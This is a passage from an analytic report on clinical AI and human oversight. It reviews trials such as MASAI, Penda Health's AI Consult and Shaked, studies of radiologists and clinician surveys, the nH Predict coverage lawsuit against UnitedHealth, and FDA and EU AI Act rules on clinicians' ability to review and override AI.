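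Monitoring has improved at hospitals like these four. All of them tuned the new model on local patients before using it, kept the old one running in the background for comparison, and checked performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Testing both models silently would have been a cleaner comparison, but they could not do this because clinical care already depended on the alerts. However, Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

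### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that arrangement or to one in which a software risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each scan. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

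Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
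| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if it resulted in at most 20% more interval cancers. The trial found 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening met that standard, but the trial did not prove that it prevents interval cancers.

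*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

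This trial shifted authority by design, since no clinician chose which women had a second radiologist look at their scans. If workload is counted in readings, a 44% reduction means about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, so only about one woman in eight had a second reading. A radiologist still read every scan, but for the other seven in eight the programme gave up the independent second opinion that used to catch one reader's mistakes.

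Whether this was a loss of control depends on whose control matters. By the tracking condition, the arrangement as a whole improved, because it found more cancers without more false alarms. But the power to decide who gets a second opinion passed to the people who chose the software and set the cutoff between 9 and 10. They can use that power responsibly only if they know what the cutoff does, as the tracing condition requires.

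A software update can change how many cancers get a second reader, even if the cutoff score stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one, on past mammograms. The old version gave a score of 10, which sends a mammogram to two radiologists, to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. The new version gave a 10 to 93.5%, which would cut the share read by only one radiologist from about 13% to under 7%. This update was an improvement, but another might not be, and the radiologists would have no obvious way to notice. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers, which screening had missed. Each gave a 10 to only about 45% of them, so more than half would have gone to a single reader.

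A radiologist reading alone may also look less carefully when she knows the software rated the scan low-risk, as the experiments on automation bias would suggest. MASAI cannot measure this effect separately, because the software both sorted and marked the scans. Any such harm was smaller than the benefits, at least over one screening round with this software.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, shows that AI support doesn't have to remove a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score passed a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had concerns. This protects the radiologists' independent judgement and adds a check on it, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of radiologists that makes single reading attractive.

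### Traffic-light alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time she finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. AI Consult then shows her one of three colours.

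- Green means that the model found no concern.
- Yellow puts a bell on the screen, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues. She may still leave her decision as it was.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how Penda settled on this design. The company first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also showed fewer red alerts for incomplete medical histories. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians worked.

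The study covered about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. A random half of the clinicians at each clinic used the tool. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda's managers judged whether clinicians acted on the alerts by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was still red. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for a comparison group who could not see the alerts, so the tool was making little difference. Penda made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and sent each clinician her own rate and her ranking among her peers. The rate fell to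 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were about 4% less common with the tool than without it in the first month, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 13% less common in the period with coaching.

Korom and colleagues recognise that a visit left in red can mean that the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or read it and disagreed. The disagreement was sometimes justified. Reviewing physicians found no meaningful error in 32% of visits where the treatment stayed red, and in more than half of those where the diagnosis stayed red. These judgements are rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. Even so, a clinic that ranks its staff by how rarely they leave an alert red gives them a reason to abandon some sound decisions. By the end of the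 study, roughly a tenth of the clinicians with the tool were leaving no visits in red. They may have agreed with every alert or stopped contesting those they disagreed with.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response was a red alert in at least one category also fell, from 45% to 35%. It did not fall in the group without the tool. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. Clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, so they could not fully distinguish better care from better note-writing.

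In a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

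The trial also has unusually good data on overrides, because a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts one by one. The panel considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of alerts, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%.

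These clinicians were free to depart from the tool. The trial added no incentives to follow it, and they departed from it at least in part four times out of five. If the panel was right, they seldom used that freedom well, so the high override rate does not show that they had good control.

The panel may have applied a strict standard, however. It found 716 choices unjustified. Even if that counts every case in which the clinician ignored the advice or followed it completely, at least 289 of the 573 cases in which the clinician partly followed it were also judged unjustified. The panel also worked from records, whereas the clinician may have known that the patient could not pay for a test or had refused it. And because the reviewers were assessing the AI's advice at the same time, they may have leaned towards it, as doctors in the experiments did.

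### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Penda's software runs automatically, but emergency doctors at an Israeli hospital had to choose to open theirs, and they did so less and less. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which *Nature Medicine* published. The trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, one of which had Shaked, a system that combines several language models.

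Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift also lowered the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about a fifth four hours later. Poor advice is unlikely to explain these declines, because reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. The odds that a doctor would use the software were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

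Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but the association with hours worked could also arise from the waiting room filling up during the day, and the fall over the four weeks could reflect fading novelty.

The pattern complicates the worry that tired doctors will lean on AI, because these doctors went back to working without it. They still made their own decisions, but they lost a second opinion when they were probably most likely to need one. The figures also record only whether doctors opened the software, so a doctor who opened it in her tenth hour may still have accepted whatever it recommended.

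The trial found no effect on how long patients stayed, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes faster with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported in July that Shaked, according to its developers, shortened the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The admission claim could still be true, because time to admission is a different measure from length of stay. The consultation claim looks optimistic beside the trial, which compared two units working at the same time.

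### Software that acts without a clinician

An override rate is informative only if a clinician is there to override the system. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist checking it. Among 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. About 13 of every 100 people with the disease would therefore be told they did not have it, and no clinician at that visit would be able to question the result. Such a system may still benefit patients if the alternative is no eye examination.

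People can review an autonomous tool's work afterwards, but small samples reveal little about rare errors. Suppose a clinic lets an agent renew repeat prescriptions, and a doctor checks 300 renewals and finds no serious mistakes. The true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Published safety checks on tools that only advise have the same limit. Before the Nairobi study, Penda audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice, but the true rate could still have been about 3%. Shaked found one inappropriate output in 100, so the true rate could be around 5%. A clinician may catch such errors when a tool advises her, but an agent that acts alone would carry them out.

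If the doctor instead has to approve every renewal before it takes effect, she can stop a mistake she notices. But she may start approving renewals without reading them, like the dermatologist who clicked "approve all", and the log would look the same as if she had read them.

A compromise is to let the software act only when it is confident and send everything else to a clinician. Decision2Care, the agent that attaches a probability to every option, could work this way, although its developers have tested it only on past admissions. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* reports an accuracy of 86.5% across 546 emergency cases. In the 269 cases where the agent was most confident, about half the total, it was right 98.5% of the time. Letting it settle those cases alone would save a hospital's doctors much work, but no doctor would review the four wrong diagnoses among them.

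Detailed logs make such errors easier to investigate. Because the agent completes a case in about two seconds, the researchers could remove a test result, run the case again and see whether the decision changed. They traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. But they could identify those four cases because they already had the recorded diagnoses, which a hospital would not have when the agent made its decision.

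## What clinicians report and what court cases reveal

A log can record that a doctor overrode an alert, but not that she had only three minutes for the patient or that her manager counts overrides. Researchers learn such things by observing and interviewing clinicians, and courts sometimes learn them by ordering a company to hand over internal documents. These methods are good for learning how clinicians lose or keep control but poor for learning how often it happens, because they usually cover few people, many of them volunteers.

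### Three radiology departments in one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months starting in January 2019, they observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool, and none of the tools explained its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's. In all three departments, the two disagreed in most cases.

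| Department | What the tool produced | What radiologists could check it against | What they usually did about a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around suspected nodules | Detailed CT scans, which they could scroll through and compare with older ones | Examined each marked spot, then accepted or rejected it |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspected tumours | Mammograms and older images, with under three minutes per patient on average | Glanced at the mark and dismissed it |
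| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same images again and kept their own estimate |

The lung radiologists had the most control over their tool. It marked three spots that one of them had not flagged. He examined each spot on the scan, rejected one and added the other two to his report. He never learned why the software had marked them, but he didn't need to, because he could look at the tissue himself. Evidence that doctors can check independently may be more useful to them than an explanation of why the software produced its result.

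The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day. They thought the tool marked too many harmless spots, and one said she would "blow so many things off". Some patients may have had an unnecessary test as a result. One radiologist called a woman back because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it harmless. The AI may have been right not to mark it, though Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term outcomes to confirm this.

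The bone-age tool gave results such as 11 years and 8 months, while the textbook had one standard image for each year of age. The radiologists could not see how anyone could be so precise, and looking at the X-ray again did not help. The developers' method could produce a map of the areas that most influenced the estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals blindly accept or ignore AI results, the arrangement is much closer to automation than to collaboration. This describes blind acceptance well, but the breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored their tools and still made the diagnoses themselves. Agency had not shifted to the software, though patients lost a possible second opinion. A hospital that counted how many radiologists opened the AI's results would have missed this, because radiologists in every department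 opened them.

The reason only the lung radiologists questioned their tool is less clear. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three influences: whether the tool reduces the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time she has, and how much information her other images provide. Each department used only one tool, so the study cannot separate their effects. Differences in attitude to AI probably do not explain why only the lung radiologists questioned their tool, because attitudes were similarly positive in all three departments.

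The lung department also showed some signs of dependence. When the AI results failed to load for one scan, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited. In the end she reluctantly wrote the report without the AI. The study did not test whether she and her colleagues had become worse at finding nodules unaided.

These observations seem to conflict with the experiment in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. One likely reason is that the hospital's radiologists had already committed to an opinion before seeing the AI's. They had also seen years of false marks, whereas the experiment first built up its participants' confidence in the tool. If a hospital replaced a poor tool with a good one, its radiologists might therefore stop dismissing the marks and start accepting them too easily.

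### What clinicians say in surveys

In a survey of American health-care workers published in June 2026, 77% of the physicians and 70% of the nurses who responded were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article, reports these figures without the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The survey cannot show that anyone has lost a skill, since a doctor may worry because she has noticed a decline in her own work or because she has read about the Polish endoscopists.

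For *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) invited 150 specialists in ten countries to take a survey in May 2026, and 118 replied. These specialists examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as flexible cameras. Of those who replied, 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode procedural skills they already had, and 83% that trainees would get fewer chances to develop such skills. AI was still uncommon in the specialty in most of these countries, so the respondents were largely predicting its effects.

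Only 38% said they already knew the concept of automation bias. After reading a definition, 81% agreed that it was clinically relevant. The two questions measure different things, although Marchi and Corbetta treat the difference of 43 percentage points as a gap in knowledge. People who have just read a description of a hazard are likely to agree that it matters. The 38% is more useful because it suggests that a hospital cannot assume its specialists have heard of the problem.

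For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians, including physicians, nurses and pharmacists, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025. Most worked in intensive care or emergency departments. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed with three of the survey's statements.

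| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding AI outputs increases trust | 79% |
| Overreliance on AI poses risks | 79% |
| AI provides reliable insights | 47% |

Many of the other 53% were neutral about AI's reliability. The typical answer to that statement was "neither agree nor disagree", and the published quartiles imply that no more than about a quarter of respondents disagreed. Many had little experience to go on, as 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice.

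Darla and colleagues interpret the gap between 79% and 47% as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency. The two answers fit that view but do not establish it, because a clinician could agree with both statements, or with only one, without contradiction. The follow-up interviews support it better. In them, an emergency physician described their approach as "trust, but verify" and said that a recommendation had to make logical sense.

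Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. Three-quarters of respondents said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a ward, compared with 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Yet when five of the interviewees discussed a man with septic shock, they were more open to AI advice on complicated choices, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure, than on the first steps, which follow a protocol. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but clinicians may be wary of AI for very sick patients in general and still want its help with difficult decisions.

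All 57 respondents in the same study rated transparency as important or very important, but when 11 clinicians compared mock alerts, 8 preferred the version that did not mention AI. Some were tired of the term, and one nurse thought that seeing "recommended by AI" everywhere could cause distrust. The mock alerts also differed in other ways, so the label may not fully explain the preference. A hospital that acted on this preference would still be hiding AI's contribution, which is about the easiest thing to disclose.

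Clinicians' statements about trust can also conflict with what they do. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists relied on AI-labelled advice even though they rated it more poorly. An explanation that increases a doctor's trust does not necessarily help her reject bad advice. A clinician who promises to verify the advice is probably sincere, but whether she can do so on a busy afternoon depends on how much time and evidence she has, as it did for the radiologists. Questionnaires rarely record either of these.

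### Supervising software that acts

Staff who expect to work with AI agents want more than a good recommendation. Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers first explained what they meant by agentic AI, and most of the discussion concerned the interviewees' expectations rather than systems they had used.

One nurse said she would welcome an agent that coordinated the next steps in a patient's care, but would want to know "what it has done and where things have been changed". Another wanted to know why a system was acting and what she could do if she disagreed. A complete log would give the first nurse what she wanted, but not necessarily the second. If an agent cancels a patient's scan at noon and the nurse reads the entry at five, she knows what happened, but the patient may have gone home before she had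 a chance to object.

Mache and colleagues use the term "second-order workload" for the checking that the interviewees expected to do. This checking could cancel out the time saved. Suppose an agent takes over an hour of a nurse's daily paperwork by performing 60 small actions. If each action takes a minute to check, the nurse saves no time. She can save time only by checking fewer of them, and one nurse feared that people would "stop questioning the system because it usually works".

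When describing the responsibility that remained with them, physicians talked more about having to answer for a bad outcome, and nurses about having to notice the error and deal with the patient. Someone else's decision to delegate could leave either group in a moral crumple zone. One physician expected to "slowly lose control" of their work as systems decided more, while other interviewees thought supervising such systems would be a new professional role.

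They wanted employers to specify which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. That is a reasonable request, but it lets employers largely decide how much control clinicians have.

### A sepsis alert that a nurse could not dismiss

An employer can take away a clinician's choice even when she doesn't trust the software. In 2023, Lisa Bannon of the *Wall Street Journal* described a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. The nurse was confident that the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can raise the white blood cell count and the software treated a high count as a sign of infection. Hospital rules required a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew blood from the patient, who turned out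 not to have sepsis.

Automation bias played no part in this, because the nurse never believed the alert. The hospital's rule settled what she did.

Such a rule can be defended, because nurses are sometimes confident and wrong, and an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than a missed infection. Asking for a second opinion before dismissing an alert is sensible if a doctor is quickly available. The threat of discipline is harder to defend when nurses risk punishment for wrongly dismissing an alert but not for wrongly obeying one, because they will then obey alerts they have good reason to doubt.

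This account comes from one nurse, who was also a union representative. It shows how a rule can override a clinician's judgement, but not how many nurses are in her position or how often their doubts are correct. A hospital could find out by asking nurses to record whether they agree with each alert before following the protocol, then comparing their answers with what happened to the patients.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

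The best-known court case about AI and medical judgement concerns insurance coverage, not treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing facility to recover, the insurer decides how long it will pay. If it stops paying while her doctor thinks she still needs care there, she must appeal, pay for the care herself or leave.

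nH Predict is an algorithm from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, and it projects how many days of such care a patient will need. Its output goes to the insurer's side, so the software does not advise the treating doctor. It can still narrow her choices, because many patients cannot afford care that their insurer refuses to cover.

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its own contracts, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth rejects this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, who said that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions are based on federal criteria and the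 member's plan.

Several claims about the case circulate as if a court had confirmed them. None has that status.

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth let nH Predict replace the promised reviewers | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
| Managers wanted stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection | STAT, a health news outlet, citing internal documents | Press report that no trial has tested |
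| Denials of such care more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict | A US Senate investigation | The court cited it when ordering disclosure; it does not establish the cause |
| The algorithm has a 90% error rate | The plaintiffs | Allegation based on successful appeals |

The reported target matters most for control. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, which summarises STAT's investigation, UnitedHealth managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee would have almost no room to disagree with the algorithm. If it applied to an average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. In either case, she could be formally allowed to depart from the projection but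 have strong reasons not to. The projection would then in effect set the length of stay, even if she thought it was wrong.

The 90% figure requires more caution. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, notes that social media posts presented it as breaking news in September 2026, almost three years after the complaint. The plaintiffs derive it from denials that were reversed on appeal. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials and members appeal 50 and win 45, the reversal rate is 90%, but those appeals cannot establish how many of the other 950 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, though some may be too ill to do so. A reversed denial is also evidence against the algorithm only if the algorithm determined the denial, which is in dispute.

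In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims in the case but let two proceed, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. One claim is that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, and the other is that it failed to deal fairly and in good faith with its members. The judge decided that federal law did not block these claims, but did not decide whether they were true.

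UnitedHealth then asked to begin with a narrow question, whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs only. The court refused. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to disclose much more, including:

- documents on what nH Predict was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to supplant physicians' decisions;
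- records of evaluation, pay and discipline, back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care;
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board on the tool, and the names of the board's members.

The staff records could show whether the reported target existed and what happened to employees who missed it. They would be more informative than any survey of those employees, who may not know, or may not want to say, how far a target influenced them. Records from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, could also show whether the pressure existed before the software.

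But the court did not make UnitedHealth hand over the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, which it considered irrelevant to the contract claims. The case may therefore establish who made the coverage decisions without revealing how the algorithm reached its projections. The District Court also left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make those decisions, saying this was an argument for a later stage.

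The plaintiffs could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) sets out one theory of damages, under which members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they had been promised. On that theory, a member whose claim the company correctly denied could still have lost money. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which can bar lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the request came too late. Georgetown Law's record of the case lists an amended answer from UnitedHealth on 4 September.

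As of December 2026, the lawsuit is still at the pre-trial stage, although several states have already passed laws on insurers' use of AI. The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other members as a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December to make that request and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial. The court issued further scheduling orders in August and September, so those dates may have moved.

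## What the law asks of human oversight, and who is held liable

UnitedHealth promised members in its contracts that physicians would make coverage decisions. Several laws place similar requirements on insurers, hospitals and software developers. Some require only that a clinician take part, while others also require that the clinician have the means to disagree.

### The American exemption for reviewable advice

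In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria.

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
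3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's purpose, intended patients and inputs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and that the output show when patient data are missing or unexpected. These recommendations are not binding, so developers may enable independent review in another way.

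The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 but did not change the criteria. It still treats a single specific recommendation as a directive, so software that gives one fails the third criterion. But the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a developer could offer software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

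This makes it easier to sell software that gives one answer instead of a list. It is uncertain whether that weakens clinicians' judgement. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses misled radiologists more often than a single diagnosis did, though the model made few mistakes in either format.

The revision also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged and that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

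### Opaque models and urgent decisions

Software can meet the fourth criterion even if its model is opaque. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official said that software using a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance accepts a summary of the general method, such as machine learning, alongside information about the data and the validation results, and does not require the clinician to follow the computation.

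The developer must still disclose a good deal. In one of the guidance's examples, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The software fails because clinicians cannot tell which information it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

Even if a developer corrected those omissions, a doctor might still be unable to recognise a bad recommendation. A list of influential variables may be hard to interpret, and a language model can cite a source that appears to support a wrong answer. The FDA official said the agency may ask for usability testing as evidence that software meets the criterion, but has no specific recommendations on what testing would show this. The criterion therefore concerns what the software is designed to let clinicians do,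 and does not require proof that they catch its errors.

Tools for urgent decisions generally fail this test, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. The agency says in its guidance that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, citing a single 2004 conference paper. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may escape enforcement, but the same software does not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. Officials said at the briefing that some 24-hour predictions could still pass, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

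The guidance lists sepsis alarms as an example of software that remains a device. Hospitals can still use them, and the FDA can require evidence about the software. This may protect patients from a poor product, but it does not give the doctor on the night shift more time to examine patients.

The test also gives more weight to the urgency of the decision than to the clinician's workload. The dermatologist with 80 referrals a day has hours to decide about each patient. Software that sorted the letters for her could plausibly satisfy the fourth criterion, but she could still click "approve all" because she was running late. The developer can describe how much time a proper review needs, but the hospital decides whether she has that time.

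The FDA has begun to consider different rules for generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, which the consultancy Innolitics describes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Under the proposed approach, the FDA would assess a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an output less directive. Proposed tests include whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

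None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments.

### What Europe will require

The European Union's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

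- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 adds duties for deployers, which include hospitals. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a hospital made a nurse responsible for overseeing a sepsis alert but forbade her to dismiss it, it would be hard to argue that she had the necessary authority. The hospital could keep that rule and assign oversight to a doctor instead.

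Article 14 comes closer than the American test to describing real control, because it covers the power to refuse as well as access to information. Its provision on automation bias is weaker because it relies on awareness, which may not prevent the bias. In Qazi's trial, planted errors lowered the scores even of physicians trained in AI.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that Article 14 gives little detail on how to exercise oversight. They imagine a clinic that buys software more accurate than its doctors, has the doctors only check the software's outputs, and assigns them more patients because checking is quicker. Every decision would still have a human overseer, but most of the doctors would probably accept whatever the software suggested, and their main function would be to take the blame.

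These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Emergency triage systems are also on a separate list of high-risk uses, to which the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

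One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which help a developer show that it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, was ready by then. The others were still in development.

The amendment changed the date, but the European Parliament also wanted it to move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would then be "high-risk" in name but have no meaningful high-risk obligations. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that governments in the Council prevailed and kept both sets of requirements in force.

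The dispute now concerns a revision of device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that, under the proposal, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical devices unless the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. If the revision passes in that form before August 2028, Article 14 may never directly govern most clinical decision support.

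### Disclosure in American health records

US rules on health-record software address transparency separately from device regulation. The federal health department certifies record systems, and since January 2025 a certified system has had to give users access to 31 items of information about any predictive tool the system's maker supplies. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, the uses its developer warns against, how the developer checked for unfairness, and how well the tool performed in validation.

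These facts could have helped hospitals choosing a sepsis model. They are less useful to a doctor during a shift, because they describe the tool in general and may be several clicks away from the alert. Some may also be missing, since a developer can report that external validation results are unavailable. A health-record company does not have to supply these facts for a tool that the hospital built or bought elsewhere.

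In December 2025, the department proposed withdrawing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. They remain binding until a final rule repealing them takes effect. If they are repealed, a hospital could still demand the same information in its contract, but a small hospital may have little power to insist.

Neither version of the federal rule gives patients a right to know that AI contributed to their care, but some states do. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

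### State laws on coverage denials

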